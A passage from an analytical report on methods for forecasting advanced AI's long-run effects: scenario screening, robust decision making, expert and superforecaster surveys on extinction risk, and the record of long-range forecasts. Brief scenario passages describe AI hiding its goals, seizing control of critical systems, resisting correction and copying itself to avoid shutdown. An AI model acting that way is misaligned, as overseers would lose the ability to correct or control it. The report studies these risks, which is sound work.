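| | Progress | 2 − 1 = +1 | −1 |
| | Rules | −2 − 1 = −3 | +3 |

Rivalry and fast progress both push towards weak safety rules, so a scenario that combines them is consistent only if its rules are weak. Morphological analysis would probably have kept the scenario with strong rules too, since strong rules can coexist with either rivalry or fast progress. Of the eight possible scenarios, the only other consistent one combines cooperation, slow progress and strong rules.

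*AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) also describes starting from an inconsistent scenario and repeatedly switching factors to the states that the other factors favour. The process either settles on a consistent scenario or repeats a small cycle of scenarios. In the example, the rules switch from strong to weak, and the scenario is then consistent.

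This method addresses lock-in more directly than ordinary screening because it looks for futures that sustain themselves. But the table doesn't include time, so it can't show how long a consistent future would last. The method also assumes that the influences never change and that nothing outside the table matters.

The result can depend on a single judgement. Suppose the experts decide that rivals fear each other's accidents, so rivalry favours strong rules by 2 points instead of counting against them. Strong rules then score 2 − 1 = +1 in the rejected scenario, which makes it consistent, and the version with weak rules fails.

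It is unclear whether anyone has published a cross-impact balance study of advanced AI's long-run effects. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels* uses AI to play the experts, but doesn't forecast AI's effects on society. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends an older, related method, cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how likely events are and how each would change the chance of the others. It cites a 2023 study that used this method to build AI scenarios. That study appears to be the one by Kilian and colleagues, which averaged ratings and didn't calculate cross-impact balances.

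### Plausibility as a test

Most screening depends on someone's sense of what is plausible, and scenario scholars still define that word differently. If Derbyshire is right that people perceive plausibility and probability in much the same way, planners who remove "implausible" futures are making probability judgements without writing them down.

That is risky for new technology. Kilian and colleagues recall that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Within 24 hours, Leo Szilard, annoyed by the remark, had worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might do it. Leading physicists asked that week to screen scenarios for 1945 might well have ruled out the atomic bomb.

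Lasting lock-in has the same disadvantage. People often judge a scenario by its resemblance to past events, so a panel might reject a million-year regime without considering Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's reasons for thinking that AGI could sustain one. The same panel would easily accept a familiar story about a company that grows too powerful, whatever its probability.

A planner can reduce the problem by asking for a reason whenever someone rules out a combination. A contradiction between two statements is a good reason. Being unable to imagine how a future would happen is a much weaker one, so it might be worth keeping a few futures that were rejected only for that reason.

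### Two scenario sets for policymakers

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) developed a set of scenarios for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They began with 25 factors and kept nine, dropping those that seemed to be mainly causes or effects of the others. Each remaining factor is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI at least triples the speed of AI research, which gives 512 possible combinations. The team ruled out certain pairs and triplets of answers, grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories, and revised these with the help of 20 outside experts. The published set has five scenarios, each with two endings.

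They explain their exclusions, so a reader can see where they ruled out scenarios that were logically possible. They rejected an American–Chinese arms race without automated AI research as unrealistic, because governments would have less reason to treat AI as a security priority. But governments could start racing because they *expected* automated research. The team also left out powerful open models that nobody misuses on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

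Another exclusion may have removed more than they intended. They ruled out a world with no international agreement where one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else and the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American, but under the published definitions both are true if it is Chinese. The rule therefore also excludes a world where China is clearly ahead, which is close to one of nonplus's two largest routes to concentrated power.

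The four listed exclusions would still leave 210 of the 512 combinations. Unless there were many more exclusions, most of the reduction came from judging which futures were similar enough to combine into one story.

The Government Office for Science started with a much smaller set of 32 combinations. For its first scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), it chose five uncertainties in 2023 and gave each two extreme outcomes. Testing each outcome against every other reduced the combinations to 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most varied and informative, rather than the five most likely.

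The update of June 2026 treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scores each one from 1 to 5. There are again five scenarios, all rewritten:

- In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than people expected.
- In Open Frontier, progress also slows, but cheap open models spread widely and criminals use them.
- In Augmented Growth, AI can do most remote work, but people stay involved and the economy booms.
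- In Transformation Economy, AI of similar ability displaces large numbers of workers.
- In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, hides its goals and gains significant control over critical systems.

Officials added the Augmented Growth scenario partly to balance risks with opportunities. That may make the set more useful in a workshop, but it doesn't affect how likely a boom is. The scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be used more widely, though the officials acknowledge that high costs, laws or public distrust might slow the spread of even very capable AI.

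| | Centre for Future Generations | Government Office for Science |
|---|---|---|
| Starting combinations | 512 | 32 in the 2023 exercise |
| Who made the final selection | The team, with expert feedback | Experts, by vote |
| Published scenarios | 5, with two endings each | 5 |
| Probabilities | None | None |
| End date | About 2032 | 2030, with brief outlooks to 2040 |

Neither set extends far enough into the future to show whether an outcome is irreversible. A regime that AI keeps in power for a thousand years and one that falls in 2045 could look identical in 2032. None of the Centre's nine factors covers whether people could reverse the outcome. The British set covers whether AI stays under control, but only up to 2030.

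Short horizons can also make a poor policy look good. A steady 1% yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to only about 4% by 2030, but 63% over a century. Convergence Analysis therefore suggests that a good strategy should keep reducing the yearly risk, though it accepts that a shorter-lived measure might be worth taking first to gain time.

### Robust decision making

If nobody will say which future is most likely, a government can look for a policy that does tolerably well in all of them. Researchers at RAND formalized this approach as robust decision making. Analysts simulate a proposed policy in many futures and note where it fails. They look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to address it, and test it again.

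Many versions of the method measure regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy would. In this invented example, a government is deciding how much of its administration to hand over to AI. The scores out of 100 show how well each policy turns out.

| Policy | AI is reliable | AI has faults that people can correct | AI resists correction | Largest regret |
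|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automate everything | 100 | 55 | 0 | 60 |
| Automate, but keep trained staff | 80 | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Ban AI from government | 30 | 40 | 60 | 70 |

Keeping trained staff is best in only one of the three futures, but it has the smallest worst-case regret. It falls 20 points short of the best option if AI is reliable and 10 points short if AI resists correction.

The table also shows that the government needs to debate the chance of reliable AI. If the two bad futures are equally likely, full automation has a higher average score only if that chance is above about 62%. Officials who can't agree on an exact figure might still agree that it is below 62%.

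The method can't make up for poor screening, though. If an earlier panel had removed the future where AI resists correction, the largest regret would be 15 points for full automation and 20 for keeping staff, so the government would choose to automate everything.

Irreversible outcomes add another difficulty because the answer depends on how bad they are relative to everything else. If people can't correct an AI system and permanently lose control, a score of 0 may be far too high. Replacing it with −10,000 would make almost any small improvement in that column outweigh large losses in the others. Planners who wanted to avoid guessing probabilities would then have to decide whether the worst future was likely enough to deserve so much weight.

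Convergence Analysis similarly concedes that most strategies will work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners will have to decide which group of scenarios is more likely. It recommends using scenarios alongside forecasting, partly because they show which questions forecasters should answer.

### *AI 2027* and the effect of detail

Other writers develop one detailed story. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the research group he leads, released *AI 2027*, which they called their best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive. They based it on trends, war games, expert comments and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. The story follows a race between American and Chinese AI projects, then splits into two endings. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sums them up as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

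*AI 2027* presents two endings without screening a full set of possibilities. Neither ending shows people losing control for a few years and then recovering it, so a reader who knows only *AI 2027* could easily think these two outcomes are the only ones possible.

Adding detail can also make a story seem more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, so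 the story made more sense to them.

A long scenario can be very unlikely even when each event in it is likely. If each new event has a 90% chance given everything before it, a scenario with 20 events has a 12% chance of being entirely right, and one with 50 has a 0.5% chance. Averaging the ratings, as Kilian and colleagues did, would hide this, because the 50-event scenario would still score 90%.

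This doesn't refute *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo never claimed that every detail would come true. He said he hoped the story would rhyme with reality. One exact route to an AI takeover might have a one-in-a-million chance even if the chance of a takeover by any route were 10%. A detailed story can also give readers good reason to raise their estimate if it shows them a route they had overlooked, but not just because they find it vivid.

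Writing out the steps also lets readers check the early ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits *AI 2027* with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026, and calls Kokotajlo's record from 2021 to 2025 eerily accurate. That record includes his 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like*. But the blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so his assessment is not independent.

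Such praise would be hard to turn into a proper score. A story gives no probability for each event, so graders can't tell whether its author was 90% or 30% sure of a success, and they can easily remember the successes better than the misses. *AI 2027* put superintelligence, its central event, at about the end of 2027, but the group's next scenario assumes that it would otherwise arrive in 2030.

The early correct predictions are mostly about what AI can do, but the endings depend on whether people can control it. Someone who expected the same coding agents but thought governments would keep AI under control could have made the same correct predictions so far.

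The AI Futures Project published the sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments make a verified agreement to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. They spend the extra decade working on alignment and spreading power, and they try to keep every step reversible. Even so, the economy roughly doubles each year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

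Kokotajlo's group calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", but considers it plausible enough to aim for. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development have already attacked the idea of a pause. A reader of the group's announcement complained that the story leaves out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies, though the government would have the legal powers and strong political reasons to do so. Such a takeover could give one leader the kind of control that the plan is meant to prevent.

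The plan forecasts that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 if the two governments don't make the agreement. Their failure to agree would not make that forecast wrong, but it would let people check the date.

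## Asking experts and forecasters about outcomes to 2100 and beyond

Scenario planners often leave out probabilities because they distrust the experts who would supply them. Other researchers ask for probabilities anyway, using a fixed procedure called elicitation. They have to decide whom to ask, how to word the question, what time span it should cover, and whether respondents may discuss their answers. Changing the group or the time span can change the typical answer by a factor of ten or more.

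### The 2022 tournament

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

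The tournament had four stages:

1. Each person made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their forecasts with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts.
3. The organisers formed mixed teams, in which the two groups tried to persuade each other.
4. Each team read another team's arguments, and everyone gave a final answer.

The organisers counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the median answers for extinction caused by AI before 2100:

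| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological experts | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| General existential-risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The intervals show how uncertain each median is because the groups were small. Individual opinions varied much more widely.

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups finished almost as far apart as they had started, despite months of debate and rewards for persuasive arguments. Karger and colleagues found this lack of movement the most puzzling result of the tournament. If each group had given the other's view equal weight, both would have ended up between 1% and 2%.

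One explanation is that neither group could show it was better at this question. The superforecasters had good records on events a year or two away, and the experts knew more about the technology, so each group could reasonably think the other had the wrong kind of expertise. The experts were also an unusual sample, since about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The Institute has since scored the tournament's nearer-term questions, but nobody can yet score the answers about 2100.

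### Sceptics and concerned experts over a thousand years

The Institute then studied the dispute more closely in an adversarial collaboration, published in 2024, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. It recruited 11 experts concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow.

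| Outcome caused by AI | Sceptics' median | Concerned experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned experts' answer for 2100 is more than 160 times the sceptics', but their answer for the next thousand years is only a third higher. This suggests that the groups disagreed more about how soon AI would do great harm than about whether it eventually would, and many of the sceptics did expect slower change.

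But the second question covers a wider range of outcomes as well as a longer period. Someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still give a high probability because they expected AI to make people miserable. The study therefore can't show how much of the increase in the sceptics' answers, from 0.12% to 30%, came from the extra 900 years.

A constant yearly risk would produce very different answers. At a constant rate, the sceptics' 0.12% for the 77 years to 2100 would add up to only about 1.5% over 1,000 years, and the concerned experts' 20% to about 94%. So the sceptics must have expected either more danger later or many bad outcomes short of catastrophe, while the concerned experts must have expected the danger to fall sharply if humanity got through this century.

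The question about 2100 is also one of the few that include a test of permanence. It counted extinction, and it counted a collapse only if the world's population stayed below a million, or its yearly output stayed below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. It would not have counted a dictatorship that lasted as long but kept population and output above those thresholds.

### AI Impacts' surveys

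AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs much larger surveys. It asks researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the fourth round, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports many of its results.

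| Survey | Respondents | Date with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

Respondents in all four rounds were also asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers in 2016 were 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for neutral, 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These add up to 80% rather than 100% because each median was calculated separately.

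By 2023, the median probability for an "extremely good" outcome had fallen to 10%, while the median for "extremely bad" was still 5%. Most researchers saw some chance of both good and bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

The later surveys also asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer to the general version of this question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. Across all versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%.

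The 2024 results were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, and they predate most of the AI agents now in use. Portfolio adds that the sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their research at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

Respondents have also moved their expected dates earlier in every round. Readers may reasonably expect them to do so again, though three revisions are little evidence.

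### How wording changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question:

| The question asked for the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from | Median | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 5% | 41% |

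Losing control of AI is only one way in which future AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the question about losing control got the higher median answer. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, as mentioning an invasion of Poland did for the forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's study.

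The 100-year limit changed the answers less than one might expect. A constant 5% chance per century would add up to 40% over a thousand years, so a question with no time limit should get a much higher answer than a question about one century. Respondents might have given similar answers because they expected nearly all the danger within 100 years, or because they hadn't thought much about the time limit. In the second case, these surveys provide little information about the period after 2123.

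The format of the question also affects the answers. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9% in the five-way question, while the mean for the general extinction question was 16.2%, even though the "extremely bad" category should include nearly everything the extinction question covers. The five-way question also assumes that high-level machine intelligence arrives, which should make the answer higher if anything. Dividing 100% between five outcomes may have reminded people how many other things could happen.

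Estimates of dates are just as sensitive to how the question is asked. In 2023, half of the respondents were given a probability and asked by what year an event would be that likely to have happened, and the other half were given a year and asked how likely the event was by then. The typical estimate of the time until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years with the first method and 34 with the second. Researchers also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although the two sound almost the same. In the 2024 round, the gap between tasks and occupations was still 56 years.

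Karger and colleagues found the largest effect in a separate experiment with college graduates. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and gave its answers in the form "1 in X". Its estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered the usual way, a reduction that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

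AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to doubt that AI researchers make the same mistake of writing 5% when they mean something like one in a million. Someone who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to type a whole number would presumably type 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who have thought a lot about AI's social effects have also seen many examples of small risks, but their estimates are similar to other people's or slightly higher. These are good reasons to think that many researchers aren't making this mistake, but they don't show that 5% is accurate.

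Survey answers are harder to use when the questions don't ask for probabilities. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked 327 computational linguists whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 36% agreed. Respondents might have agreed because they thought the chance was 1% or because they thought it was 50%.

### The criticism from University College London

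O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all. They argue that AI Impacts treats its respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that its questions hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also argue that the question about extinction gives respondents no way to describe the risks of AI in other terms.

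Their own survey of 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 instead asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. About 4% named alignment and control, and 3.9% named the concentration of power.

The 3% and AI Impacts' 5% are compatible because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is the probability that a typical researcher assigns to extinction. If every researcher gave a 5% chance to extinction and a 95% chance to widespread misinformation, they might all name misinformation as their greatest worry. Someone could also rank extinction second, and the answers wouldn't show it. O'Donovan and colleagues therefore have good evidence that most researchers are more worried about nearer problems, but not that they think the chance of extinction is negligible.

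AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are unreliable, but defends collecting them because people had often claimed that nobody who worked in AI was worried. Governments also have to guess a technology's effects when they decide whether to speed it up or regulate it, even if nobody writes the guesses down.

Researchers also disagree about response rates. AI Impacts got answers from 15% of the people it contacted in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for their own survey, but AI Impacts puts that survey's rate at 4%. The 7.6% figure counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4% figure counts only the responses that O'Donovan and colleagues analysed.

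A survey that 85% of people don't answer could in principle be badly wrong. If all the non-respondents would have answered below 5%, fewer than one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 would have given 5% or more. AI Impacts has several reasons to think its non-respondents are not so different from its respondents. Its invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, it paid people about $50 to take part, and 95% of those who began answering in 2023 finished. Most importantly, respondents who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the result can't be due only to worried people being more likely to reply.

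AI Impacts admits a more serious weakness for anyone interested in irreversible outcomes, which is that the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. Nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to each, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that many newspapers nevertheless reported a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity.

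### Two surveys from 2026 and the effect of selection

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In April and May 2026, it asked them how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. It defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a professional in the top 10% on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers.

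The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, experts expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%) and an even chance only in the late 2050s.

The panel also rated how important AI would be in 2040. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would be as important as agriculture and an 11% chance that it would be as important as the rise of humans. Together, these give roughly a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040, compared with about 32% for the superforecasters. Both groups had raised their expectations since the previous summer, the superforecasters by more.

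Experts and superforecasters now largely agree about when AGI will arrive and how important it will be, but they may still disagree about extinction. The sceptics and concerned experts in the 2024 study also agreed about the arrival of powerful AI, and that did little to settle the rest of their dispute.

A very different group answered questions in February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, even though the definition required AI that could automate over 90% of jobs, including physical ones.

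People rarely choose a career in preventing extinction if they think it very unlikely. A high estimate from this group therefore reflects who joined the field as well as the danger itself. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and attendees chose whether to release their answers. The estimate could still be right, since people who study a real danger would also be more worried than everyone else.

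The audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave even more extreme answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer before the event, to a question adapted from AI Impacts, was in the 40% to 60% band. The paper attributes the difference from AI researchers partly to who chose to attend, but also to changes in the question's wording and two years of AI progress between the surveys.

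| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date | 10% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |
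| Harvard audience | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 40–60% |

Both the people and the questions change from row to row, so the table as a whole does not show that alarm has grown over time. Only the two AI Impacts rows use the same wording with similar groups of people.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that selection may also skew surveys of AI researchers toward people who are optimistic about their field's potential, since doubters are less likely to enter it. That could make their dates for advanced AI too early, though the effect on their estimates of risk is unclear.

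### What the surveys ask about power and lock-in

Most of these surveys ask about extinction or about an outcome that combines extinction with disempowerment. None of them asks for the probability that a small group will take control of the future, or that one set of values will prevail for centuries. As a result, there is no suitable estimate from a large group of experts to compare with nonplus's 23%.

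Several surveys come closer, but they measure something else:

- In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 73% of respondents said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. Grace and colleagues point out that people might give this answer because they think the outcome likely or because they think it terrible.
- Respondents to the same survey also rated how likely the leading AI systems of 2043 were to have each of 11 traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only one with a median below an even chance. This bears on Carlsmith's argument, but not on whether the systems would succeed.
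- At the 2026 summit, 43 of the 59 attendees wanted more resources to go towards preventing humans from using AI to take over, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. Some attendees had already read memos from the organisers' reading list that recommended this, and their answers are about funding, not likelihood.
- According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative counted the centralisation of power among the major risks from AI. This appears to be *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts. They looked only five years ahead.

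Questions about deaths would miss irreversible outcomes that kill no one. According to a *Bloomberg* report carried by Insider.gr, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in late spring about an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity. That definition excludes a regime that took over without bloodshed and lasted a million years.

The gap may be partly because extinction is much easier to define than disempowerment. Some summit attendees said they would not count a future as disempowerment if human values still shaped it, even if AI made the decisions. Others expected permanent disempowerment to be much more likely than extinction but weren't sure it would be bad. Two people could therefore expect the same future and give very different answers.

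A survey could ask separately for the chance that fewer than 25 people control most of the world's military power in 2100 and, if so, the chance that they or their chosen successors would still control it in 2200.

### Predicting what another group will say

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting another group's answers, which makes it usable for questions about 2100, whose outcomes will be known too late to reward today's forecasters for accuracy. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed the method in a 2021 paper, *Reciprocal Scoring*, and the 2022 tournament used it for questions that nobody could check in time.

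In a simple version, the organisers recruit two groups of skilled forecasters who don't communicate, and each person predicts the other group's median answer. Closer predictions earn larger rewards. Forecasters who expect the other group to study the evidence carefully do best by doing the same. A lazy answer, or one designed to attract attention, will usually earn them less.

The organisers also need a suitable penalty for inaccurate predictions. Squaring the difference, which is common for ordinary forecasts, works badly for very small probabilities. If the other group's median is 0.38%, a prediction of 0.001% is 380 times too low and a prediction of 1% is less than three times too high, but 0.001% gets the smaller penalty because it is closer in percentage points. Basing the penalty on the ratio between the prediction and the median would fix this.

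Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasters rewarded for predicting other people's answers were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the events themselves. This is encouraging, but the questions were short-range. People learn from experience how such events tend to turn out, and nobody has that experience with AI-caused extinction.

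If both groups share a mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards them for repeating it. Suppose everyone has read that AI researchers put the risk at 5%. If each forecaster privately believes the risk is 1% but expects the others to say 5%, they will all be paid for saying 5%. A forecaster with excellent reasons to think everyone else is wrong will lose money by reporting their own estimate.

The choice of the other group also matters. A superforecaster asked to predict the AI experts' median could correctly answer 3% while still believing 0.38%. That would show that the superforecaster understood the experts, which would rule out a simple misunderstanding between the two sides but wouldn't help decide which side was right.

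### Conditional questions about nearer events

The adversarial collaboration relied more on conditional questions. The participants looked for events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. Each person gave the chance of the event, then the chance of catastrophe if it happened and if it didn't. In this invented example, the event is an independent test that shows AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown:

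| | Sceptic | Concerned expert |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event by 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | 1% | 26% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it doesn't | 0.02% | 14% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |

The overall figures can be calculated from the others. For the concerned expert, 0.5 × 26% + 0.5 × 14% = 20%. A forecaster whose answers don't fit together in this way has to change at least one of them, so the questions can be used to find inconsistencies decades before 2100.

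They also show how hard it is to bring the two sides together. The sceptic and the expert are about 20 percentage points apart. If the event happens, both raise their estimates, but the gap widens to 25 points. If it doesn't, the gap narrows to 14. Each expects most of the change to come from the other's estimate. The sceptic, who thinks the event unlikely, expects the gap to shrink by about 5 points on average, while the expert expects it to shrink by less than half a point.

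The real participants had similar trouble. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Most of their disagreement was about matters that no event before 2030 seemed likely to settle.

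In 2030, the organisers can score the forecasts of the event, but not the claims about what the event implies for 2100. If the test finds nothing, nobody will learn whether the sceptic's 1% estimate was right. Participants also may not change their minds as they said they would, which the Institute could check by asking them again.

Conditional probabilities can mislead policymakers, too. Suppose forecasters give a higher chance of catastrophe if the United States and China sign an AI safety treaty than if they don't. The treaty might still reduce the danger. Governments may be more likely to sign one after a frightening accident, so a treaty would be evidence that the risk was already high. To find out whether a treaty helps, the organisers have to ask forecasters to compare two worlds that are alike until the decision to sign.

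For lock-in, the most useful conditional questions would be about duration. Forecasters could estimate the chance that a government run largely by AI lasts 10 years, then the chance that it reaches 20 if it has reached 10, 40 if it has reached 20, and so on. If the government's risk of ending is the same every year, the first two chances should be equal because both cover 10 years, and later ones should fall as the periods get longer. Rising chances would mean the forecasters expected the government to become more secure with age. People could score the first answers within a few decades of such a government taking power, but estimates for the step from 10,000 years to 20,000 would still depend on the same arguments about storage, drift and rivals.

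## How past long-range forecasts have fared

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but people have been forecasting decades ahead since at least the 1960s, and many of the dates they forecast for have passed. If those older forecasts did well, that would be some reason to trust the new ones. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the record of such forecasts in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He found it hard to learn much from that record, mainly because few people had made forecasts that anyone could score.

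### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many of the old forecasts are too vague to check. In 1964, somebody predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. A precise forecast can also be hard to check. Researchers found two sources for checking a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but neither had a figure for that year.

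Most forecasters gave no probabilities, so their results are hard to judge. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time did well if they were 50% sure of each one, but badly if they were 90% sure. It is also usually unclear how difficult the predictions were, because nobody recorded what a simple method, such as extending the current trend, would have predicted at the time.

Muehlhauser adds that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on hand-picked examples. Proponents cite forecasts that look prescient, and skeptics cite embarrassing failures. The examples that survive are probably unrepresentative anyway, since people have more reason to remember a strikingly right or wrong forecast than a roughly right one.

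To get a fairer sample, Muehlhauser commissioned a study that aimed to check at least 400 old forecasts. The study treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which led to some odd verdicts. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study marked it as 13 years off because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. He advises against drawing any major conclusions from the results.

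He thought the best evidence came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) scored experts' probabilities for events such as elections and changes in economic growth. The table converts Tetlock's published scores into more familiar units. A gap of 15 points means, for instance, that events given a 70% chance happened 55% of the time.

| Forecasts | Typical gap between probabilities and actual frequencies | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
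|---|---|---|
| Experts, short-term | 15 points | 16% |
| Experts, long-term | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-experts, short-term | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-experts, long-term | 14 points | 13% |

Tetlock later wrote that experts' accuracy had declined toward chance five years out. The decline was smaller than Muehlhauser had expected from that description, but the experts had predicted little of the variation in the short term either. The long-term forecasts usually looked only three to five years ahead.

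### Twenty-five years of bombs and borders

Tetlock had also asked a few people for 25-year forecasts, the last of which came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

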